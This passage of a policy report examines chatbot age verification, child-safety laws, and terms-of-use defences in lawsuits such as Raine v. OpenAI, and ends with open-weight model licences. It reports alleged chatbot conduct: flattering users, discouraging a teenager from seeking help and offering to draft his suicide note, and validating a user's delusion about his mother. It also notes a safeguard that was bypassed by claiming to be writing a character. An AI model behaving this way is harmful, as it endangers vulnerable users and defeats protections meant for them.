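|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% | 47% |
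| 9 | 95% | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% | 7% |
| All children | 93% | 19% | 42% |

Accuracy rose to 99% in the longer chats, where explicit statements followed the hints. It was lower for hints partly because refusals counted as wrong answers, and the chatbots gave an estimate after only 46% of the children's hints.

The averages don't show how much recognition varied with age. After six hints, the chatbots recognised 10 of 15 five-year-old characters as children but only one of 15 eleven-year-olds. Eleven-year-olds are probably much more likely to use a chatbot alone, so guessing age from hints works worst for the children a provider most needs to identify.

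In 720 chats with a child character, no chatbot blocked the user. Two chatbots suggested involving a trusted adult, but neither told the child to ask permission to use the chatbot.

Figueira and colleagues suspect "willful ignorance". The chatbots guessed the ages of teenagers and adults more readily than those of children, and some wrote in a childish style while insisting that the user was not a child. In one chat, ChatGPT correctly worked out that a user born in July 2020 was 5, then said it was joking and that the user was 16. The companies may have trained their models to avoid identifying children, but a more ordinary explanation is that language models often copy a user's style and make mistakes in arithmetic.

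The failure to block anyone is harder to excuse because it seems easy to fix. The researchers built their own age-gated chatbot by instructing Google's Gemini 3 model to track the user's likely age and end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It blocked the child in 59 of 60 short chats that stated an age. Because its instructions also told it not to be hasty, it blocked only 6 of 72 children after a single hint, and all six were five-year-olds. In the longer chats, it blocked every child before the fourth request to guess their age.

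The audit did not test systems that estimate age from an account's history, such as the one OpenAI launched that January, because the researchers used the chatbots without logging in. Their age-gated chatbot would also be easy to evade, since a 10-year-old who is blocked after mentioning their age can start a new chat without mentioning it. Figueira and colleagues accept this, but argue that blocking would still stop children who try a chatbot innocently and would not make an effort to get around a rule.

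### Actual knowledge

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act may discourage companies from finding out which of their users are children. A general-audience service that gains "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13 must get a parent's consent or delete the child's data and stop collecting more. A company that never finds out can keep the user and the data. Better age detection therefore gives a company more legal duties, even if it has no more young users than its competitors.

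The law limits how far a company can ignore signs that a user is a child. Under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance quoted by Figueira and colleagues, a company may have actual knowledge "where a child announces her age under certain circumstances", such as in a public post. The FTC alleged in 2019 that Google knew children were using YouTube. In 2019 and 2024, it alleged that TikTok knew about millions of children on its platform and let them stay. Some states also treat wilful disregard of a user's age as actual knowledge.

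Figueira and colleagues argue that a child who types "I am 9 years old" into a chatbot has given the company actual knowledge of their age. This is plausible, since the company's software processes the message and responds to it, but the company could answer that no employee read it. A mention of homework is weaker evidence, and a statistical estimate that an account probably belongs to a child may not count as knowledge. The researchers want regulators to clarify the standard for chatbots. Even if regulators decided that explicit statements count, a company could still avoid producing estimates that suggest a user is a child by not running an age model.

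European data protection law is stricter than US law with companies that do not check their users' ages. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika's terms excluded young children, but its sign-up page asked only for a name, an email address and a gender, and the app kept working even when users said they were underage. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million, partly because it had lacked any age check, and found that the check it had since added was deficient. In the United States, Luka's ignorance of its users' ages might have been a defence.

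### OpenAI's age prediction

In January 2026, OpenAI stopped relying solely on the birth dates ChatGPT users entered to determine their ages. It had announced the change in September 2025, weeks after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18. Its signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user discusses. The stated age still counts, but the model can overrule it. Users who say at sign-up that they are under 18 get the teenage protections automatically, which makes sense because few people have a reason to pretend to be younger.

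For accounts that the model places under 18, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI says it also defaults to this restricted version when it has too little information or is not confident about someone's age. The restricted version has been called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026.

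An adult whose age the model misjudges can prove it through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie and document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. The January announcement promised that misjudged users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. But the help page offers verification at any time only to adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version. Other users have to check whether their account is eligible.

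The model estimates whether a user is under 18, and neither document describes a separate test for users under 13. An 11-year-old identified as a minor would apparently stay on ChatGPT in the teenage version, even though OpenAI's terms exclude children that young.

### Missed minors and restricted adults

Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, which is the best public figure for its miss rate. ChatGPT has roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, so at that rate about 12 million of them would get the adult version.

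OpenAI may have improved the model since. The minors it misses probably skew older, because a 17-year-old's habits are much more like an adult's than a 13-year-old's are.

Whether 12% is an improvement depends on what share of young ChatGPT users had typed an adult birth date. Ofcom put the equivalent share among British children on social media at about a fifth. If ChatGPT's was similar, age prediction would have cut the number of missed minors by a little under half.

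The model also misclassifies some adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who found themselves in the teenage version and felt that correcting the mistake would invade their privacy. OpenAI's announcement and help page don't give the rate of such errors.

A model of this kind typically estimates the probability that a user is under 18, and OpenAI chooses how high that probability must be before restrictions apply. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer minors but wrongly restricting more adults. The table shows this effect, assuming 100 million minors and 900 million adults a week. Every error rate except the 12% is invented.

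| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Minors treated as adults | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of restricted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12% | 2% | 12 million | 18 million | 17% |
| Medium | 5% | 10% | 5 million | 90 million | 49% |
| Low | 2% | 25% | 2 million | 225 million | 70% |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one would protect 7 million more minors and restrict 72 million more adults, or about ten adults for each minor. That may still be worthwhile, because a restricted adult keeps most of the service and may never notice the limits. In the voice-cloning example, a false alarm meant losing access altogether. The limits are a greater burden for a novelist who writes violent scenes, or for anyone who needs the full version but does not want to send a stranger an image of their face.

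### Adult mode and companion chatbots

The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on what the adult version contains. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised it for December 2025, but the company moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 and later delayed it again. According to Keegan's account of the Journal's report, people inside OpenAI worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get in because the age model was imperfect.

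A 12% miss rate might be acceptable for a filter on dieting advice but is much harder to defend for erotica. OpenAI could use age prediction to apply the general limits and require a selfie or document from anyone who wants sexual content, as British law in effect requires of pornography sites. Adults who never asked for that content would not have to prove their age.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, could not as easily offer teenagers a milder version, because open-ended conversation is its main product. Families had sued the company over harm to their children, including the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats, after a transition period with a daily limit that started at two hours. It also introduced its own age-estimation model, backed by an outside verification company. Figueira and colleagues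 note that neither Character.AI nor OpenAI has disclosed much about how its age estimation works.

The more a restriction takes away from teenagers, the more reason they have to lie about their age. A 15-year-old who can still do homework with ChatGPT for Teens may see little reason to evade its limits. A teenager who loses a chatbot character after months of daily conversation has a strong reason to open a new account with an earlier birth year. Companies that impose stricter limits therefore need stronger age checks.

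### New York's law

New York has passed a law that bars chatbot companies from relying only on a user's claim to be an adult. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, which LaCasse calls a short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, says more than 300 of the state's mental health practitioners endorsed it.

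The text of the law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" features that companies must keep from minors. They include:

- output suggesting that the chatbot is human or has emotions
- flattery
- encouragement to keep conversations secret
- promotion of suicide or disordered eating
- the use of personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before.

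The law covers almost any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. It exempts workplace systems, and it also exempts customer service bots and research or technical tools that can discuss only those subjects.

The law lets a company offer the listed features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the company has used a permitted method to establish this. It defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, which resembles the federal standard. But a company that never checks fails the second condition, so it gains nothing by not knowing a user's age. The law firm Fox Rothschild contrasts this with most companion-chatbot laws, which protect minors only where the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor.

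State regulations will determine which methods companies may use. Until those regulations take effect, a company must choose a reasonable method that guards against circumvention, and it may accept a self-declaration only from a user who claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

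The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data. Contract terms that shift liability to users are void, so a company could not avoid these penalties by having users click to accept responsibility.

Companies could comply with the law without checking ages by removing the 12 features for everyone in New York. Few adults would miss a chatbot that encourages secrecy, but many would want one that remembers an illness they mentioned last week. Most companies will therefore probably check ages for at least some features.

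California took a different approach in September 2026. Levy reports that the state will require developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show what they did to eliminate those risks and submit to an independent audit.

### The proposed EU Kids Act

The European Union may also regulate how chatbots treat minors. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms. The Commission has since asked the public for comments (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). The European Parliament and member states can still change the proposal.

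The proposal generally bans social media accounts for children under 13. Galissaire explains that it has no equivalent ban for chatbots. Article 14 instead requires chatbot providers to make these children's access depend on tools that a parent controls. It also sets design rules, which *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes in detail. Companions and general chatbots that minors can access must avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers must assess the risks before launch and, unless they are small businesses, keep monitoring them afterwards. By default, a chatbot may not reuse what a minor said in earlier conversations.

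The memory rule has an exception for safety. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day. A chatbot with no record of the first conversation could miss the danger. New York's list of unsafe features also limits memory but has no such exception.

Like the birth-date field, the parental tools depend on users giving their real age. If a provider has no other age check, a 12-year-old who claims to be 18 will never encounter them. Parents may not step in either, since those in the French survey underestimated how often young children used AI, and 42% said they had no support in helping their children with it. The rule against designs that create dependence could still protect that 12-year-old, because it applies to any chatbot that minors can access, whether or not the provider knows a particular user's age.

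A U.S. Senate bill from Ted Cruz and three colleagues, *To require the creation of family accounts for children*, would require family accounts for children who use chatbots and "verifiable parental consent" for teenagers. Companies would need evidence that the consent came from a parent, so a teenager ticking a box on the parent's behalf would not be enough.

### The case against compulsory checks

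The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank partly funded by technology companies, objects that compulsory age checks burden every adult to find a minority of children. It prefers a "child flag" that parents can set on a child's device and that websites and apps would have to respect. Adults would not have to prove their age, and companies would not need to collect documents.

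A flag would work well for families who used it. But parents who did not know their child used chatbots would probably not set one, and the French survey suggests there are many such parents. Figueira and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which people verify their age once on their own device, which then sends each service only an age range, such as under 13 or over 18.

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation worry more about anonymity. In July 2026, the European branch of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that keeping under-13s out could mean checking the ages of huge numbers of people, at the expense of their fundamental rights (MLex, *EU experts' child-access report criticized over age-verification risks*, 2026). The group wanted the EU to enforce its existing Digital Services Act before writing new rules.

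France's Constitutional Council has accepted part of this argument in a case about social media. In August 2026 it struck down a ban on social media for under-15s, Inside Privacy reports, holding that the ban restricted free expression disproportionately and that the legislature had not provided adequate privacy safeguards for the required age checks. Better safeguards would answer the privacy objection but not the free-expression one. New York's law is less exposed to the free-expression objection because it restricts what chatbots do with minors rather than banning minors from using them.

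The privacy objection is particularly serious for chatbots because people tell them about illnesses, debts and affairs. A leak that linked those conversations to a passport would be worse than the Discord breach. OpenAI reduces that risk by using Persona, which keeps the check separate from the chatbot. New York goes further and requires immediate deletion, which Persona's seven-day limit may not satisfy.

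Age prediction needs no documents, but it analyses the habits of people who never agreed to prove their age. OpenAI lets eligible users opt out of prediction by verifying their age, so an adult who objects to the analysis has to show Persona their face or a document.

Requiring parental consent creates a different problem for teenagers who cannot safely ask for it. A 15-year-old who wants advice about a violent father would need permission from a parent, possibly from him. A rule that let teenagers use a restricted chatbot without parental consent would avoid this problem. ChatGPT for Teens works roughly this way in practice, although OpenAI's terms still require a parent's permission.

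## Accepted terms of use as a defence in court

OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide, OpenAI argued that a 16-year-old had broken this rule and others. The case raises the question of how far a provider can defend itself with terms a user accepted, and whether those terms affect anyone else.

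### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Negligence requires proof that a company was careless, but under strict liability a company can owe damages for an injury from a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

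The suit concerns GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT known for flattering and agreeing with users. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, chat logs in the complaint showed the model discouraging Raine from seeking mental health help and offering to help him write a suicide note. The family also alleges that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

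OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to any harm. It cited three rules in its terms:

- Users under 18 need the consent of a parent or guardian.
- Users may not use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.
- Users may not bypass its safeguards.

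OpenAI also cited its "Limitation of liability" clause, in which users acknowledge that their use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk" and that they will not rely on its output as their only source of truth. It argued that Section 230, which shields websites from some lawsuits, barred the family's claims. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

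Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family says Raine easily got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". It also alleges that OpenAI's rules required GPT-4o to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant. If that is right, this safeguard worked much like an attestation gate, because an unverified statement of purpose was enough to get an answer.

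It appears that the case has not reached trial and that the court has not ruled on the terms of use or Section 230. The claims about what caused Raine's death and what OpenAI knew are therefore still only allegations and denials. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits over ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. More evidence may become public. OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal, but its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family has chosen to keep only part of them secret.

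### When a click forms a contract

The "sole risk" clause can bind a user only if the user agreed to it. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers California said that an online contract can bind a user who has not read the terms only if the website gives reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user does something that unambiguously shows agreement.

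The company in *Berman* met neither condition. Its notice was in tiny grey type, and the screen did not tell users that pressing "continue" meant accepting the terms. A box marked "I agree" beside a clearly visible link normally satisfies both conditions. Users can accept the terms without opening the link, so arguing in court that almost nobody reads such documents rarely helps them.

People often say that clicking to accept terms of use "shifts liability" to the user. This can mean that the user bears a loss the provider would otherwise pay for, that the provider owed less to begin with, or that the provider escapes its duties to people outside the contract. A valid click can do a good deal to shift losses to the user, but much less to release the provider from its duties to outsiders.

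### Disclaimers, liability caps and indemnities

A disclaimer is a statement that the provider does not promise something, such as accurate answers, or does not accept responsibility for it. A liability cap limits how much the provider must pay if it is at fault. An indemnity is a promise by the user to cover the provider's costs if someone else sues over what the user did.

OpenAI's consumer terms at the time of Raine's death capped the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. A subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. A court might well enforce the cap against an adult who lost a day's work when ChatGPT went offline.

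Courts are much less willing to enforce such clauses when someone is injured or killed. California's Civil Code forbids contracts that excuse a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule also prevents a company from capping damages for wilful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a mother had signed a release before her 14-year-old daughter drowned at a city summer camp. A release can cover ordinary negligence in some circumstances, but the court held that it generally cannot cover gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care.

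Strict product liability is even harder to disclaim. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a driver and his sister were injured when his new car crashed, allegedly because the brakes failed. The dealer had limited its responsibility in the sales contract, but the California Supreme Court held that this was no defence to a strict liability claim.

Under these rules, it matters whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the "sole risk" clause is unlikely to defeat the Raines' strict liability claim. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the family would have to prove negligence, and the clause might help OpenAI unless its conduct was worse than ordinary carelessness. The family's allegation that OpenAI twice changed its rules to keep ChatGPT engaged in conversations about self-harm could therefore matter to the contract defence as well as to fault.

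A company may be unable to collect on an indemnity because the user has no money or can't be found. Suppose a fraudster clones a man's voice and uses it to steal $50,000 from his mother, and a court orders the voice-cloning company to repay her. The company could seek the $50,000 from the fraudster under an indemnity clause, but it would have to find them first. If it has only an email address, the indemnity is probably worthless. An indemnity from a film studio is worth much more, because the studio has assets and a reputation to protect. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, only businesses and other organisations had to give an indemnity.

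### Contracts with minors

Even a perfectly drafted contract is hard to enforce against a child, because US states generally let minors cancel, or "disaffirm", most of the contracts they make. The rule is meant to protect young people from their own inexperience and from adults who might exploit it. It puts the risk on the adult or company that deals with them.

California's Family Code lets a minor cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies within that period, their heirs or personal representative can cancel it. The Raines could therefore try to cancel whatever contract their son had with OpenAI, including the "sole risk" clause.

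To show that Raine broke the rule on parental consent, OpenAI has to point out that he was a minor without a parent's permission, but those are the facts that make his contract easiest to cancel. A parent's genuine consent would have put OpenAI in a stronger position, since California courts have enforced releases that parents signed for their children. With only an unverified rule in its terms, OpenAI can argue that Raine misused the service, but it has no such agreement with a parent.

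A minor's right to cancel a contract has limits. States differ on whether minors lose it by lying about their age. Courts may also stop a minor from keeping the benefits of a contract while rejecting its burdens. In *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012), a federal court in Illinois held that children who continued to use Facebook could not escape the clause in its terms that specified where lawsuits must be filed. That reasoning fits poorly when the user has died.

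OpenAI could still argue misuse if the contract were cancelled, because that argument does not depend on a contract. Similarly, a ladder manufacturer does not need to prove that someone accepted any terms to argue that they misused the ladder.

### Misuse that a company could foresee

Under US product liability law, the maker of a dangerous product cannot defeat every claim by listing forbidden uses on the label, because people predictably ignore labels. California's standard jury instruction requires a company that blames the harm entirely on misuse to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should count as the sole cause of the harm.

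OpenAI's usage policy makes it hard to prove that the misuse was unforeseeable. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, the company's filing said that its policies "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm". OpenAI evidently considered that possibility when it wrote the rule. The ban on bypassing safeguards similarly suggests that OpenAI expected some users to try. Teenagers using a popular website without asking their parents is also a highly foreseeable form of misuse.

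OpenAI can respond that foreseeing a general risk does not make it responsible for every case. It wrote a rule, gave Raine a crisis line and told him many times to seek help. It may persuade a jury that no reasonable design would have stopped someone who kept finding ways around the warnings. The terms help show that the company acted carefully, but they are not very strong evidence, and the jury would probably learn more from how the safeguards performed in the conversations.

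The jury could also divide the blame. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that an injured person's fault can reduce damages even under strict liability. If a jury valued a loss at $10 million and assigned 20% of the fault to the user, the company would owe $8 million. OpenAI's claim that misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part" allows for this result. But a jury would judge a 16-year-old by the care expected of someone of that age and experience, and breaking a rule he may never have read would be weak evidence of fault.

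Under one of California's tests for a defective design, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits, considering how serious and likely the harm was and whether a safer design was feasible. The family's point about copyrighted material suggests that OpenAI could also have blocked conversations about self-harm. OpenAI could answer that ending such conversations automatically would frustrate novelists and cut off people in distress. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the Raines present the lack of effective content safeguards as the design defect.

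An early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* favoured this approach. A mother sued Character.AI over her son's death, and the company argued that its chatbot was a service. The court disagreed because the complaint blamed alleged defects in the chatbot's design, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). The court let the claims proceed but did not find that the design was defective, and a federal ruling from Florida does not bind a state judge in San Francisco.

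Even a defence that eventually succeeds can be expensive. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that companies may first have to hand over records of their design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. If the judge lets the product claims continue, a user's click on "I agree" does not spare the company from this disclosure.

### People who never clicked

A contract generally binds only the people who make it. If a user ticks a box saying that a stranger has agreed to have their voice cloned, the stranger has not agreed to the service's liability cap, its indemnity or anything else. The Speechify complaint relies on the same distinction between the person who clicks and the person affected. The provider may be able to claim money from the user who lied, but it still has to answer the stranger's claim on its merits.

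In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had been using ChatGPT, murdered his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then killed himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. His estate and his mother's have sued OpenAI separately. OpenAI could try to use terms Soelberg accepted as a defence against his estate's suit, but his acceptance could not waive his mother's rights.

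A user's family is in a more complicated position. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* names Matthew and Maria Raine as plaintiffs both individually and as "successors-in-interest" to their son. As successors, they bring the claims he could have brought if he had lived, and any valid term he accepted applies to those claims. They also sue as individuals for their own loss, and they accepted no terms on their own behalf.

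But California courts sometimes let a dead person's agreement defeat the family's claim too. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old had signed a release before he drowned in a scuba class. An appeal court held that he had accepted the risk, so the organisers could use the release as a defence against his parents, who had signed nothing. The Raines can distinguish that case because their son was a minor, and because drowning is an obvious danger of scuba diving, while suicide is not an obvious danger of using a homework tool.

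When someone other than the user sues, OpenAI has to rely on other defences. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. The company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that it has also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. These arguments may succeed, since US law often limits a company's duty to protect people from a customer's crimes. They don't depend on the gunman having accepted a usage policy.

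A third party can also ask a court to make a provider act. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended for several weeks, after his former girlfriend alleged that he used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault, but a blocked account may help someone in danger more than the right to sue for damages later.

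An outsider can also be a company, such as the insurer Nippon Life, which sued OpenAI in March 2026 over a person who used ChatGPT to conduct a court case without a lawyer. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Disclaimers can sometimes weaken an outsider's claim without binding the outsider. They did so in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia.

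In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Riehl discovered the error within about an hour and a half and never published the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI.

The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI's terms and the ChatGPT website warned that answers could be wrong, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things. ChatGPT had also told him in the same conversation that it could not open the link he had given it.

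Walters had not accepted OpenAI's terms in that conversation, and the ruling did not depend on his acceptance. The disclaimers mattered because they affected how Riehl would understand the words, and a false statement damages someone's reputation only if somebody might believe it. A warning beside each answer would probably have worked as well as a clickwrap, and perhaps better, since users are more likely to see it.

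The case offers only limited support for disclaimers as a defence. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and that he had no damages to recover, so OpenAI would have won without the disclaimers. If Riehl had published the accusation, his readers would not have seen OpenAI's warnings, and the effect on Walters could have been far worse.

A disclaimer about accuracy is even less useful in a case like Raine's. His parents mainly complain that ChatGPT encouraged and helped him, which could be just as harmful to someone who knew that its answers might contain mistakes.

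### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act could protect OpenAI from lawsuits by users and outsiders, whether or not they accepted the company's terms. The 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a defamatory comment on a forum, the victim can usually sue the commenter but not the forum.

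A chatbot is different because the company's own software writes the reply. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, which seems to describe OpenAI. The company could argue that the output comes from the user's prompts and from text other people wrote. Supreme Court justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 hearing that the law would not protect AI-generated text, but the Court did not decide the point.

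California judges have recently refused to give social media companies immunity for harmful design. One judge sent three cases about young users' mental health to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). In February 2026 another tentatively rejected TikTok's motion to dismiss California's claims about algorithms that keep children scrolling (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*). OpenAI's claim to immunity looks weaker than those companies' claims, because they mostly display what other people create. But the judge in the ChatGPT cases may see the law differently, and an appeal court may ultimately decide the question.

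### The states' suits against OpenAI

State governments can also sue without having been customers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe. Because they are enforcing their own laws, a user's agreement to use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" does not prevent the states from suing.

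*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states allege the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app were part of a false appearance of safety. The states also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out which users are children. The second accusation may raise the question of what counts as "actual knowledge" of a child's age.

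An age rule that nobody checks can hurt the company that wrote it. In the Raine case, OpenAI cites the lack of parental consent as a sign of misuse. A state could cite the same fact as evidence that OpenAI told parents it had a rule but did little to enforce it.

OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI introduced age prediction, parental controls and ChatGPT for Teens after Raine's death. These measures may help it defend its current product, but they are not evidence of the protections a 16-year-old had in April 2025.

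## Acceptable-use licences on downloadable models

OpenAI can suspend a ChatGPT account because the model runs on computers OpenAI controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Some of these open-weight models come with a licence that forbids certain uses. Once a user has accepted the licence and downloaded the model, the developer can rely on little except the user's promise to follow it.

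### What a Llama user agrees to

Meta publishes a family of open-weight models called Llama. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. They accept the agreement by clicking "I Accept", or simply by using any part of the model. In return, they must:

- follow Meta's usage policy
- include a copy of the licence with the model, or with any product that contains it
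- request a separate licence if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out
- cover Meta's costs if someone else brings a claim over their use
- delete the model if Meta ends the licence because they broke it.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans fraud, malware, impersonating people without their consent and removing the model's safety measures. It also bans use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Some of the rules prohibit legitimate work. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity supplier that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's grid, which would break the ban on operating critical infrastructure.

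Other developers' licences are similar. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) analysed 77 clauses from seven licences. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and nearly all the clauses simply prohibited a use.

Meta's licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, contains a rule that is precise but impossible to police. It excludes individuals who live in the European Union. According to Meta's FAQ, an EU resident employed by a company based elsewhere may use the models for work but not for personal projects. Whether the copy on that person's laptop is licensed therefore depends on what they are using it for.

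### The gate on Hugging Face

Many people download models from Hugging Face, where a model's owner can require users to request access. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that approval is automatic by default, so anyone who shares their personal information gets access. The owner can add questions to the request form, or switch to manual approval and accept or reject each request.

Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* describes how users request access to Llama 2. They log in, open the licence, fill in some details, tick a box to acknowledge the terms and click "Submit". An approval email should arrive within one working day.

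The model's owner learns who requested access and what they wrote on the form. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a list of approved users and an access report that the owner can download. These records might help identify someone who later breaks the rules, provided they gave their real name and downloaded the model themselves.

Manual approval lets the owner reject applicants, but the decision may still rest on self-declaration. In a post titled *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, an applicant who gave an affiliation with China's Harbin Institute of Technology asked Meta to reverse its refusal of access to an image model. The post gives no reason for the refusal, but US restrictions on exports to that university, in place since 2020, may explain it. If so, the applicant was refused because of an honest answer, and a less honest applicant could have given a different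 affiliation.

Even careful vetting fails if one approved user shares the files. In February 2023 Meta released the first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved individually. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Llama 4's licence allows redistribution, so someone who gets access from Meta can legally post a copy on a website that doesn't restrict access, as long as they include the licence.

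### Enforcing the promise after download

According to Meta's FAQ, once someone has downloaded a model, the company "cannot access, view, or use your inputs or outputs" unless the user shares or publishes them. A model's owner on Hugging Face can revoke a user's access at any time, but this only blocks further downloads. Meta's licence requires users who break it to delete the model, but Meta would have to take their word that they had.

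Meta provides an email address for reporting violations. To use it, someone has to notice the misuse and work out that Llama was involved, which may not be obvious from a scam message. Meta then has to identify the user and bring a case in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction under the licence.

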